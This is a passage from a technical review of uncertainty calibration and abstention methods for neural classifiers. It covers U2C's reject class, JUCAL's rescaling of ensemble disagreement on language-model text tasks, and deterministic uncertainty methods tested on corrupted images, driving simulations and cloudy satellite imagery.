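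A finite NLL is only a weak advantage, though, because replacing the 0 and 1 in the hard rule with 0.05 and 0.95 would also make its NLL finite, without any fitting. The paper's ImageNet tables report error and ECE but not NLL.

### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz split its validation images in half, using one half to choose θ, g and the temperature, and the other for testing. They also tested on three sets of shifted images that still belong to the 1,000 classes: ImageNet-v2, ImageNet-C (artificially corrupted photographs) and ImageNet-R (artistic renditions). Another five sets contained only out-of-distribution images. Two of these, NINCO and SSB-Hard, look similar to the known classes, while iNaturalist, Texture and OpenImage-O should be easier to distinguish from those classes.

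They used four epistemic scores:

- MaxLogit is minus the largest logit.
- ASH sets most of an image's features to zero and the rest to a constant.
- The Mahalanobis score fits a normal distribution to each class's features and measures the distance to the nearest class mean, taking account of the spread.
- KNN is the average distance to the k nearest images in a validation set.

The next table gives part of the results for ResNet50, a standard image network. The columns marked "linear" are for a version of U2C, from the appendix, in which g is a straight line. "Hard" means reject-or-classify. All figures are percentages.

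| Score, images | Error: hard | U2C | Linear | ECE: hard | U2C | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit, ImageNet test half | 25.2 | 25.4 | 25.5 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| MaxLogit, ImageNet-C | 67.7 | 68.2 | 68.3 | 48.0 | 47.6 | 21.8 |
| KNN, ImageNet-R | 81.4 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 54.5 | 57.4 | 41.0 |
| KNN, NINCO | 73.3 | 68.2 | 63.7 | 35.1 | 31.0 | 20.6 |
| KNN, iNaturalist | 58.5 | 51.1 | 34.9 | 19.6 | 14.6 | 20.0 |
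| ASH, iNaturalist | 15.9 | 15.7 | 50.3 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 29.7 |
| Mahalanobis, ImageNet test half | 34.1 | 33.6 | 31.7 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 14.4 |

U2C raised ECE in only two of the 40 combinations of score and image set, both with KNN on shifted images. It raised the error rate in 12, but never by more than one point. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz reasonably conclude that U2C usually helps and does little harm when it doesn't. They used one fixed split and gave no error bars, so changes of a few tenths of a point are hard to interpret.

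On an out-of-distribution set, the error rate is the share of images that the classifier did not refuse. With KNN on iNaturalist, U2C lowered this rate from 58.5% to 51.1%, so the classifier still named an ImageNet class for about half the images.

Part of the gain comes from refusing more often. This is clearest with MaxLogit, where the score u is the largest logit with its sign reversed, so U2C compares that logit with a function of itself. As long as g rises with u, this amounts to a single threshold on the largest logit, and U2C makes the same decisions as reject-or-classify with a different θ. The results fit this, since error with MaxLogit rose slightly on every set of familiar or shifted images and fell on every out-of-distribution set. An engineer could have made the same trade by setting θ at, say, the 94th percentile instead of the 95th.

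KNN gives better evidence for combining the two sources. Its error on the ImageNet test half fell from 27.4% to 27.1%, and the classifier refused more images in all five out-of-distribution sets. Lowering θ could not have produced both changes, because extra refusals never reduce the error on familiar images. The logits must therefore have provided information that the distance did not.

The same combination did worse on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. One likely reason is that corruption and unusual drawing styles lower the logits, so the extra class more often has the highest score on images that do have a correct answer.

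### The Mahalanobis score on its own calibration data

Under reject-or-classify, the Mahalanobis score had an ECE of 7.7% on the half used for calibration and 21.4% on the test half. Its error rate also rose from 24.9% to 34.1%. The halves come from the same source, and the other scores changed by less than a point, so a difference between the images can't explain the gap. The paper doesn't comment on it.

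The most likely cause is that the normal distributions were fitted to the calibration half. A class mean lies closer to the images that went into it than to new ones. Scores on the calibration half would then be too low, which would make θ too low, and the classifier would refuse far more than 5% of new familiar images.

The numbers are consistent with this. Every familiar image that the hard rule refuses counts as an error made with full confidence, so it adds its full share to ECE. A rise of about 14 points in ECE suggests that the classifier refused roughly 19% of the test half instead of 5%. The error rate would rise by less, because the network would have misclassified some of those images anyway.

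The gap was similar for ResNet152, where ECE rose from 7.2% to 19.0%, and smaller for a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, where it rose from 7.4% to 11.2%. Overfitting would produce that pattern too, since the transformer describes each image with 768 features and the other two networks use 2,048. The paper does not say which images it used for the normal distributions, so overfitting remains an inference.

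If this is right, some of the Mahalanobis score's lead over the other three scores would come from refusing almost four times as many images as intended. With the Mahalanobis score, the classifier answered only 30.8% of the NINCO images, against 67.6% to 77.2% with the others. U2C fits g on the calibration half, where the problem doesn't appear, and it lowered the ECE on the test half only from 21.4% to 19.8%.

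### The estimator supplies its own labels

A more general problem with the relabelling step is that the labels contain no information about unfamiliarity beyond what is already in u, because an input gets the label c + 1 if and only if its score is in the top 5%. If the score ranks screwdrivers as more familiar than most cows, nothing in the relabelled data contradicts that ranking, because the data contains no screwdrivers. The fit can change how much weight the score gets against the logits, but it cannot detect errors in the score's ranking.

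An uninformative score would reject 5% of any set of images, giving an error rate of 95% on out-of-distribution images. ASH, one of the better scores on ResNet50, came close to that on the vision transformer ViT-B-16, with an error of 91.2% on iNaturalist. U2C reduced this to 84.1%, but reject-or-classify with MaxLogit had an error of 52.4% on the same images. Although U2C used the same logits, it still classified most of the images because its fit relied on the nearly useless ASH score.

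The labels cause trouble in the other direction too. With no restriction on g, the best fit is the hard threshold that U2C was meant to replace. Write S for the sum of exp(z) over the c class logits, and t for the extra logit. A relabelled input then contributes

log(1 + S / exp(t))

to the total loss, which falls towards zero as t grows. With logits 3 and 1, it is 0.35 at t = 4 and 0.001 at t = 10. For an input that keeps its original label y, the contribution is

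log(S + exp(t)) − z_y

which is lowest when t goes to minus infinity. Since u alone determines which inputs have which label, a sufficiently flexible g can satisfy both demands, with a huge negative value below θ and a huge positive one above it. The output is then (0.9, 0.1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) again.

Any softness in U2C must therefore come from limits on the shape of g. The paper describes g only as nonlinear. Neither the main text nor the appendix specifies the family of functions or any penalty on steepness, so anyone repeating the experiments would have to take this choice from the code that Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz published.

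The results suggest that the fitted curve was quite steep. On the calibration half with MaxLogit, the hard rule had an ECE of 7.0%, and about five points of this should come from the 5% of familiar images that it refuses with full confidence. If U2C had made those refusals much less certain, most of the five points would have disappeared, but ECE fell by only 0.7 points. With a straight line, which can't jump at θ, it fell by 5.1 points. Likewise, on ImageNet-C, the curve left ECE near 48% and the line more than halved it. The curve seems to have kept much of the hard rule's certainty, although it was not a perfect step, since the paper's plots show predictions at all levels between acceptance and refusal.

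Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz use the linear version to argue that the nonlinearity matters. It does for ASH, whose error on iNaturalist rose from 15.9% to 50.3% with the linear version. But the linear version had the lower ECE in about four-fifths of all comparisons. With KNN, it cut the error on iNaturalist to 34.9%, much further than the nonlinear version did, but raised the error on Texture from 10.5% to 26.7%. So the shape of g often mattered more than the choice between U2C and the hard rule, and there is no way to tell from familiar data which shape will suit the unfamiliar inputs that turn up later.

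The labels also affect what the extra probability means. Every relabelled image belongs to one of the 1,000 classes, and the network may classify many of them correctly. A value of 0.245 for "neither" therefore estimates the chance that a familiar image with these logits and this score would be among the 5% with the highest scores. It does not estimate the chance that the image is out-of-distribution, which depends on how common such images are where the classifier is used. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) includes this share explicitly, as π, when it defines the best strategies for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The 5% in U2C is a convention unrelated to π.

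Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz take the score as given and acknowledge that a good one is hard to get, since a network's features may leave out the one property, such as colour, that makes an object unusual. They also ask, without testing it, whether relabelling the classifier's confident mistakes as c + 1 might help in applications where abstaining is less harmful than a wrong answer. This would add information that u doesn't contain, namely where the network is actually wrong, and would address the circularity directly.

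Later methods for combining the logits with an epistemic score mostly get their labels from other sources. *UAC* (2025), a method for gesture detection, trains a second classifier that takes the logits and a predicted epistemic uncertainty and outputs a corrected class. Like MacKay's formula, it treats the logits as normally distributed, but it learns to predict their variance. Heiss and colleagues use no extra class and fit two constants to the true labels of familiar data. Fitting to true labels can at least show when a score is a poor predictor of mistakes on familiar inputs, but it still gives no information about inputs from new classes.

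*SCOD* (2024) handles new classes using a labelled sample of familiar data and an unlabelled mixture of familiar and out-of-distribution inputs, so nobody has to mark which inputs are unfamiliar. A hospital could collect such a mixture by keeping the scans that arrive during the first weeks of use, but it would have to run the classifier without this correction during those weeks.

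## Rescaling the disagreement of an ensemble

An ensemble's averaged prediction includes a correction for epistemic uncertainty, because when members disagree, their average is less confident than they are. But the correction is only as large as the disagreement, which is a by-product of how the networks were trained. JUCAL, short for Joint Uncertainty Calibration, fits two constants after training without changing the networks. One adjusts how confident each member is, and the other adjusts how far the members differ. Heiss and colleagues designed it for ensembles in which the members' confidence and their disagreement are wrong in opposite directions.

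### Where the disagreement comes from

Strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, can produce such an ensemble. It keeps each network's logits small, which makes the predictions underconfident even where data are plentiful. It also pulls the members towards similar solutions, so they differ too little where data are scarce. The ensemble overstates aleatoric uncertainty and understates epistemic uncertainty, so no single temperature can correct both.

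*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) provides some evidence of this on real images. Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured how far each test image was from its nearest training image. The entropy of the ensemble's predictions rose with this distance, as it should, but not by enough, so confidence rose relative to accuracy.

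Training choices other than weight decay also affect the disagreement. In most deep ensembles, the members differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, attribute most of the variety among members to the starting weights. Bootstrapping, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, adds more variety because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Some researchers recommend it, while others train every member on the full dataset, partly because deep networks lose accuracy with less data. Two teams with the same data could therefore report quite different epistemic uncertainty for the same input.

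Practitioners usually choose weight decay by tuning a single network. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared this with tuning for the negative log-likelihood of the whole ensemble, using four or eight networks on image, graph, tabular and text data. The ensemble did best with weaker decay on all but the text data. On the tabular data, the best value was about a third of the single-network one. Using that value lowered the error rate from 3.31% to 3.16% but raised the expected calibration error from 0.1% to 0.4%, so tuning for the ensemble doesn't guarantee better calibration.

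They also tried stopping the training when the ensemble stopped improving, rather than when each member did. The networks then trained for longer, which lowered their disagreement on the tabular data, raised it on text and hardly changed it on images and graphs. The effect is so unpredictable that it would be hard to control the disagreement this way.

### Calibrating before or after averaging

With ordinary temperature scaling, one can either fit a temperature for each member and then average the probabilities (calibrate-then-pool), or average first and fit one temperature to the result (pool-then-calibrate). Rahaman and Thiery proposed the second method after finding that the first can do considerable damage. Their results for networks trained on all of CIFAR-100 were:

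| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Pool-then-calibrate | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Averaging well-calibrated networks raised ECE from 2.1% to 13.2% because the ensemble became underconfident. The highest class probability in an averaged prediction can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities, so an ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. The calibrated members had an average confidence of about 71%, which matched their accuracy. The ensemble was right 78.4% of the time, but its average confidence could not exceed about 71%, and disagreement among the members lowered it further.

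For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery put an exact size on the effect. Let p be the probability of the first class and let y be 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. Their score is the average of

(y − p)² − p(1 − p)

The score is zero for a calibrated classifier and negative for an underconfident one. Averaging the members' probabilities lowers the score by twice their variance. For example, if two calibrated members give 0.9 and 0.7 on some inputs and 0.7 and 0.9 on the rest, the variance is 0.01 and the ensemble's score is −0.02. So an ensemble of calibrated members is calibrated only if the members always give the same probabilities.

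The damage comes from fitting a separate temperature to each member's accuracy. A single temperature shared by all members and fitted to the NLL of the averaged prediction leaves the members slightly overconfident and the average roughly calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery found that this worked about as well as pool-then-calibrate. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) also found that applying a temperature before averaging was only slightly better than applying it after.

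Pool-then-calibrate is a good default, but it assigns the same confidence to any two inputs with the same averaged probabilities, even if the ensemble members agree on one and disagree on the other.

### Two constants

JUCAL works on the members' logits before the softmax. Write f_m for the logits of member m and f̄ for the mean of all members' logits. The prediction is the average over the members of

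softmax( (f̄ + c₂ · (f_m − f̄)) / c₁ )

The constant c₂ multiplies each member's distance from the mean. Values above 1 increase the disagreement, values below 1 reduce it, and zero removes it. The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature that all members share, and it is the only adjustment left when c₂ = 1. A grid search picks the pair with the lowest NLL on held-out labelled data.

Suppose the two members of an ensemble have logits of 3 and 1 for the first class in a two-class problem. Their probabilities are 0.953 and 0.731, which average to 0.842. Doubling the disagreement moves the logits to 4 and 0, the probabilities to 0.982 and 0.5, and the average to 0.741. If both members have a logit of 2, there is no disagreement to double, and the average stays at 0.881.

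Adding a c₁ below 1 raises confidence where the members agree, while c₂ keeps it low where they disagree:

| Correction | Logits 2 and 2 | Logits 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.842 |
| Pool-then-calibrate, T = 0.8 | 0.924 | 0.890 |
| Pool-then-calibrate, T = 1.25 | 0.832 | 0.792 |
| JUCAL, c₁ = 1, c₂ = 2 | 0.881 | 0.741 |
| JUCAL, c₁ = 0.8, c₂ = 2 | 0.924 | 0.747 |

Only the last correction raises one confidence and lowers the other. With an abstention threshold of 0.9, the classifier would now answer the first input and still abstain on the second.

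This is close to MacKay's correction, which averages the sigmoid over a distribution of logits. In those terms, JUCAL multiplies the variance of the logit by c₂² and fits c₂ on labelled data, whereas MacKay's formula uses the variance without rescaling it.

The constants correspond only roughly to the two kinds of uncertainty. Ideally, rescaling the disagreement would change only the mutual information. The example with logits 3 and 1 nearly achieves this: doubling the disagreement raises the mutual information from 0.07 to 0.26 bits and leaves the members' average entropy at about 0.56 bits. But c₁ also divides the distance between the members, and Heiss and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that a large c₂ can lower the estimated aleatoric uncertainty.

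Stretching can also change the predicted class, which pool-then-calibrate never does. If three members have logits of 8, −1 and −1, their average probability for the first class is 0.51, because the one very confident member outweighs the other two. With c₂ = 2, the logits become 14, −4 and −4, the average falls to 0.35, and the prediction switches to the second class.

Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, in *CLEAR*, apply the same idea to regression, where the task is to predict a number with an interval around it. They multiply the aleatoric and epistemic interval widths by separate constants and add the results.

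### Results on text classification

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on stored predictions from language models that another group had fine-tuned. The models had 17 million to 770 million parameters and included versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5. The six tasks were to classify encyclopaedia entries (DBpedia), news articles, film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), sentence pairs (SetFit) and tweets. Each task had a full version and a "mini" version, which used 10% of the training data for fine-tuning.

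The ensembles were built greedily, by repeatedly adding the model that most reduced NLL on the validation set until there were 5 or 50 members. The same validation set was then used to fit c₁ and c₂. The main baselines were the uncorrected ensemble and pool-then-calibrate.

Besides NLL, they measured the size of prediction sets, meaning how many classes one has to list, on average, to include the true one 99% of the time (99.9% for DBpedia). The results for the full tasks, where "PTC" is pool-then-calibrate, were:

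| Task | NLL: 50, PTC | 50, JUCAL | 5, JUCAL | Set size: 50, PTC | 50, JUCAL | 5, JUCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.0331 | 0.0288 | 0.0290 | 1.35 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| News | 0.1510 | 0.1423 | 0.1479 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| SST-2 | 0.1130 | 0.1090 | 0.1143 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| SetFit | 0.5309 | 0.4972 | 0.4965 | 2.65 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| Tweets | 0.4758 | 0.4680 | 0.4772 | 2.23 | 2.06 | 2.13 |
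| IMDB | 0.1042 | 0.0983 | 0.1005 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The paper's abstract reports reductions of up to 15% in NLL and 20% in set size, but typical gains were smaller. With 50 members, the median reduction in NLL relative to pool-then-calibrate was about 6% on the full tasks and 2% on the mini ones. With 5 members, it was 7% and 4%. The median reduction in set size with 50 members was about 8% on the full tasks and 7% on the mini ones. The 20% reduction came from the mini version of DBpedia, while on IMDB the sets hardly shrank. According to the paper, JUCAL with 50 members had a lower NLL than every ensemble without JUCAL on all twelve datasets, but on the mini version of IMDB, pool-then-calibrate with 50 members had a slightly lower NLL (0.1255 against 0.1257).

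Five members with JUCAL had a lower NLL than 50 with pool-then-calibrate on four of the six full tasks, but on only one of the six mini tasks. Models trained on little data, as in the mini tasks, are individually worse, so averaging more of them probably helps in a way that rescaling can't replace. The five members with JUCAL had smaller prediction sets on nine of the twelve tasks.

Heiss and colleagues describe the saving in computation as about tenfold. The saving should be smaller for the full versions of DBpedia and SetFit. Only 25 models were available for these, so an ensemble of 50 must contain repeats, and a repeated model needs to run only once per input.

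The most relevant result for abstention is that JUCAL changed the order of the inputs. It lowered the 50-member ensemble's selective risk on SetFit, averaged over all levels of coverage, from 9.8% to 7.6%, while pool-then-calibrate left it at 9.8%. The gains were much smaller on the other tasks, partly because their selective risk was already low.

Not all of this is due to c₂. Calibrate-then-pool, which has no such constant, also improved the ranking and the prediction sets and came second to JUCAL overall, so much of JUCAL's lead over pool-then-calibrate may come from scaling the members before averaging. The order mattered more here than in the earlier experiments with copies of one architecture, possibly because these ensembles mixed very different language models. However, calibrate-then-pool was among the worst methods on ECE, as one would expect from Rahaman and Thiery's results if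 each member had its own temperature.

A further check compared the mini and full versions of the tasks, since more training data should reduce only the epistemic part of the uncertainty. After JUCAL, the estimated epistemic part for the 50-member ensembles was lower in the full version of all six tasks, while the aleatoric part did not consistently fall. This is encouraging, although Heiss and colleagues call these estimates noisy and hard to compare between datasets.

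They also call the paper a preliminary version of an ongoing project. The error bars come from five random splits of the validation and test data with the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results would vary with newly trained networks. The calibration sets were large, with 5,000 to 112,000 labelled texts. In every mini task, the calibration set was at least about twice the size of the training set, and in practice most people would use many of those labels for training.

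### Shared errors and unfamiliar inputs

Stretching the disagreement has no effect when all the members agree. Suppose ten networks have all learned from photographs in which the cows stand on grass. If they are shown a dog in a meadow, all ten might give "cow" a logit of 5. Each member's distance from the mean is then zero, so with c₁ = 1 the confidence is 0.993 for any c₂. A higher c₁ would lower the confidence, but it would do the same for real cows. Shared mistakes like this are only one of the components of error that ensembles leave out.

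JUCAL also multiplies the disagreement by the same factor for every input. If the members' logits differ less on an unfamiliar input than on a familiar one, they still will after rescaling. The method can therefore correct the overall size of the disagreement, but not errors in how the disagreement ranks inputs.

The size of c₂ is hard to fit because members tend to agree on familiar data. If two members' logits are 2.1 and 1.9, doubling the disagreement lowers the confidence only from 0.880 to 0.879. A calibration set full of such inputs barely constrains c₂, so the fit depends on the minority of inputs with substantial disagreement. Li and Hoiem had a similar problem when familiar validation data gave their novelty score a weight of zero.

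Small errors in c₂ can matter a great deal far from the training data. Many neural networks extend their logits almost linearly outside the familiar range. Take two members whose logits are 3x and x, where inputs near x = 1 are familiar, and keep c₁ at 1:

| c₂ | Confidence at x = 1 | At x = 10 | As x grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.842 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0.753 | 0.866 | 1 |
| 2.1 | 0.729 | 0.634 | 0.5 |

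Without stretching, confidence goes to 1, and a temperature can only slow this down. Once c₂ exceeds 2, the second member's stretched logit is negative and increasingly opposes the first. Heiss and colleagues rightly present this as an advantage over temperature scaling, since a large enough c₂ can reverse the growth in confidence. But c₂ = 1.9 and c₂ = 2.1 give almost the same predictions at x = 1, where the calibration data are, and opposite behaviour far from those data.

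Heiss and colleagues expect JUCAL to be more robust to distribution shift than methods that ignore epistemic uncertainty, but they offer no guarantee for extreme shifts. They demonstrate JUCAL far from the training data only on small artificial problems. In the text experiments, the test and calibration data came from the same tasks, so the improvements are evidence about familiar inputs.

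## Single-pass estimators under distribution shift

An ensemble runs several networks on every input, which can be too slow for uses such as driving. Distance and density methods are faster because they need only one pass through one network. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) calls them deterministic uncertainty methods because the weights stay fixed. In its tests, the methods took 0.35 to 0.55 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary network and 5.17 for ten passes of Monte Carlo dropout.

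Researchers have mostly judged the scores by whether they separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, for example photographs of animals and vehicles from photographs of house numbers. Several methods do this well, but in use the data often change gradually, as when fog thickens on a road, and the network's error rate rises as the change grows. A score can be good at detecting house numbers and still fail to track that rise, which leaves the corrected confidence too high.

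### Feature collapse

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes DDU, one of the simplest of these methods. Like the Mahalanobis score, DDU fits a normal distribution to each class's features, but its score is the negative log density at the input's features.

Estimators that measure distance or density in feature space work only if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. Training doesn't require a classifier to keep information that doesn't help separate its classes. If a network can separate cats from dogs by ear shape, it may give a fox almost the same features as a cat. This is called feature collapse, and after it happens, no distance or density computed from those features can distinguish the fox from a cat. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the collapse either. In an example from *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), two small networks had the same accuracy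 on artificial two-class data, although only one had collapsed features.

The usual protection is to make distances between features reflect distances between inputs. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, the features f should satisfy

a · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ b · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

with a above zero. The lower limit keeps different inputs from having the same features, and the upper limit keeps small changes to an input from moving its features far. In a residual network, each layer computes x + g(x), and spectral normalisation ensures that g stretches distances by at most a factor L. If L is below 1, g can't fully cancel the difference between two inputs, and the layer satisfies the condition with a = 1 − L and b = 1 + L.

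This guarantee is weak in deep networks. With L = 0.5, one layer shrinks distances by half at most, but 20 such layers could shrink them to about a millionth. In practice, L is often above 1, and the lower limit then no longer holds. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) reports that most work on single-pass methods gets better results with L above 1. It also points out that layers that reduce an image's resolution cause some collapse themselves, because they lose fine detail. SNGP applies spectral normalisation only to the convolutions. According to *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the features, can stretch distances by up to about 12 times unless they are limited too.

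Familiar data are also a poor basis for choosing how strong the protection should be. Postels and colleagues chose the strength that gave the lowest validation loss. On handwritten digits, this was L = 6 for both SNGP and DDU. DUQ adds a penalty to the training loss for the same purpose, and the best penalty was zero. Li and Hoiem's novelty term also usually received a weight of zero when it was tuned on familiar validation data.

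*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measures how far the features of an existing network have collapsed and adds a single-pass uncertainty score without retraining the network.

### Ranking errors on corrupted images

Postels and colleagues compared six deterministic methods:

| Method | Protection against feature collapse | Source of the score |
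|---|---|---|
| SNGP | spectral normalisation | output of a Gaussian-process layer |
| DUQ | penalty on the network's gradients | distance to the nearest class centre |
| DDU | spectral normalisation | density of the features |
| MIR | extra task of reconstructing the input | density of the features |
| DCU | pretraining to tell individual images apart | density of the features |
| PostNet | training term that spreads the features out | density of the features |

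The baselines were Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble and the entropy of an ordinary network's softmax output. All the networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Each test image had one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise or motion blur, at one of five severities.

Of the six methods, only SNGP outputs probabilities, so the researchers could not use ECE. Instead, they tested whether wrong answers had higher uncertainty scores than right ones. They call this calibration, but it tests only the order of the scores, not their size.

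They used two measures, AUROC and rAULC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. To calculate rAULC, they sorted the answers from lowest to highest score, averaged the accuracy of the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on, divided this average by the overall accuracy, and subtracted 1. They then divided the result by the value for a perfect ordering, so 0 is random, 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than random.

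One very confident mistake can sharply lower both AUROC and rAULC. If ten answers are ranked from most to least confident and the sixth, eighth and tenth are wrong, AUROC is 0.86 and rAULC is 0.82. If the tenth answer moves to first place, they fall to 0.52 and −0.26.

For each corruption, the researchers pooled the clean images with all five severities. To do well, a score therefore had to be higher for a wrong answer on a slightly blurred image than for a right answer on a badly blurred one. The next table compares these results with those for detecting foreign images. All values are AUROC, and the detection columns are for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

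| Score | Ranking errors, CIFAR-10 | Ranking errors, CIFAR-100 | Detecting house numbers | Detecting CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.885 | 0.820 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.750 | 0.992 | 0.921 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
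| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.743 | – | – |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | 0.843 | 0.766 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.663 | 0.638 |

DCU shows most clearly that an estimator can detect unfamiliar images well and still rank errors poorly. It detected house numbers almost perfectly, but it ranked errors hardly better than softmax entropy on corrupted CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100. MIR was also better than dropout at detection but much worse at ranking errors. Only SNGP ranked errors better than softmax entropy on both datasets, and it still did worse than dropout and the ensemble.

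The detection results varied more than the paper's summary suggests. DDU did badly at both tasks here. On another foreign dataset, STL10, the ensemble reached 0.875 and the best deterministic method reached 0.752.

The test is a little unfair to a score that measures only epistemic uncertainty, because some errors come from overlap between the classes, and a density shouldn't be expected to predict those. But accuracy also falls as the corruption gets worse, and a good epistemic score should track that decline. Postels and colleagues argue that an uncertainty estimate must be informative about the classifier's errors to be useful, which seems right for an estimate used for tempering or abstention.

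They also tested whether stronger protection against feature collapse improves the ranking, using digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. The improvement was clear only for MIR, which doesn't rely on distances between inputs. They suspect that pixel-by-pixel distances are a poor measure of how similar two images are. For example, moving a digit a few pixels to the side changes many pixel values without making the digit unfamiliar.

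### Street scenes at dusk

The same researchers then tested semantic segmentation, where the network assigns a class such as "road" or "building" to every pixel. They ran one test on corrupted photographs of city streets (Cityscapes) and another in a driving simulator, CARLA, where they could change the conditions in small steps. In the simulator, they trained on midday scenes, then lowered the sun from 90 degrees above the horizon to 5 degrees below it and added rain in four steps.

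SNGP, DDU and MIR were the only deterministic methods that they could apply at this scale. DUQ didn't converge, DCU needed too much computation, and PostNet was unstable. The results for ranking wrong pixels above right ones were:

| Score | Cityscapes: AUROC | rAULC | CARLA: AUROC | rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
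| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |

On CARLA, DDU's density was almost unrelated to which pixels were misclassified, and it ranked pixels slightly worse than chance. A general failure of the network can't explain this, because it segmented clean scenes almost as well as the other networks did.

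Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat softmax entropy here too. Their results support this for Cityscapes but not for CARLA, where SNGP was very slightly behind on both measures and softmax entropy had the highest rAULC of all the methods. The advantage of dropout and ensembles was therefore much less clear under the more realistic shift.

An average can still hide important differences. In a scene with the sun below the horizon, all the networks labelled most of the sky as "building", and the ordinary network gave this wrong label the highest confidence.

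### Two earlier benchmarks

Before this, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, had tested methods that do output probabilities, using 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. Calibration got worse with every method as the shift grew. The table gives the ECE on a typical corrupted version of the data (the median) and on a bad one (the 75th percentile):

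| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, bad case | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling, fitted on clean data, removed about three fifths of the calibration error in the typical CIFAR-10 case but little more than a third in the bad case. On ad-click data, it raised the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.7% to 11.3%. The ensembles did best on images, but even they did badly on a harder task with genetic sequences from known and unknown bacteria. On that task, when the best method was at least 90% confident in an answer, it was right less than 65% of the time.

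*What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) presents UIMNET, a set of tests that measures detection of unseen classes rather than gradual shift. They trained on 266 ImageNet classes and tested on 266 others from the same collection, so that a method couldn't succeed just by noticing a different source. Softmax entropy from an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.869. But when they set the threshold at the 95th percentile for familiar images, as in reject-or-classify, it flagged only 38% of the images from unseen classes. A detector with a seemingly good AUROC can therefore miss most images from unseen classes, because AUROC also counts thresholds that would reject far more than 5% of familiar images.

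Spectral normalisation made detection slightly worse in UIMNET, and DDU's density score was not competitive. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz think the large number of classes may have made densities harder to estimate.

### Satellite images under cloud

The most recent of these studies, *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a correction fitted on clean data still works under a severe shift. It used 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. The researchers kept the encoders fixed and trained a linear classifier on the features for each of four datasets.

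They then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five severities. Cloud covered about 20% of the pixels at the lowest severity and all of them at the highest. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per dataset and never adjusted it for corrupted ones, because users would rarely have labelled examples of the corruption in advance.

Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at cloud severity 3 and 15% at severity 5, and almost every classifier became overconfident. At severity 3, temperature scaling raised the average ECE slightly, from 40.0% to 40.3% for the satellite encoders and from 24.1% to 25.1% for the photograph encoders.

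These averages combine increases and decreases. For one photograph encoder, Swin-Tiny, temperature scaling raised ECE by 6.9 points at severity 3 and 8.3 at severity 5, probably because its classifiers were underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature was below 1 and made them even more overconfident under cloud.

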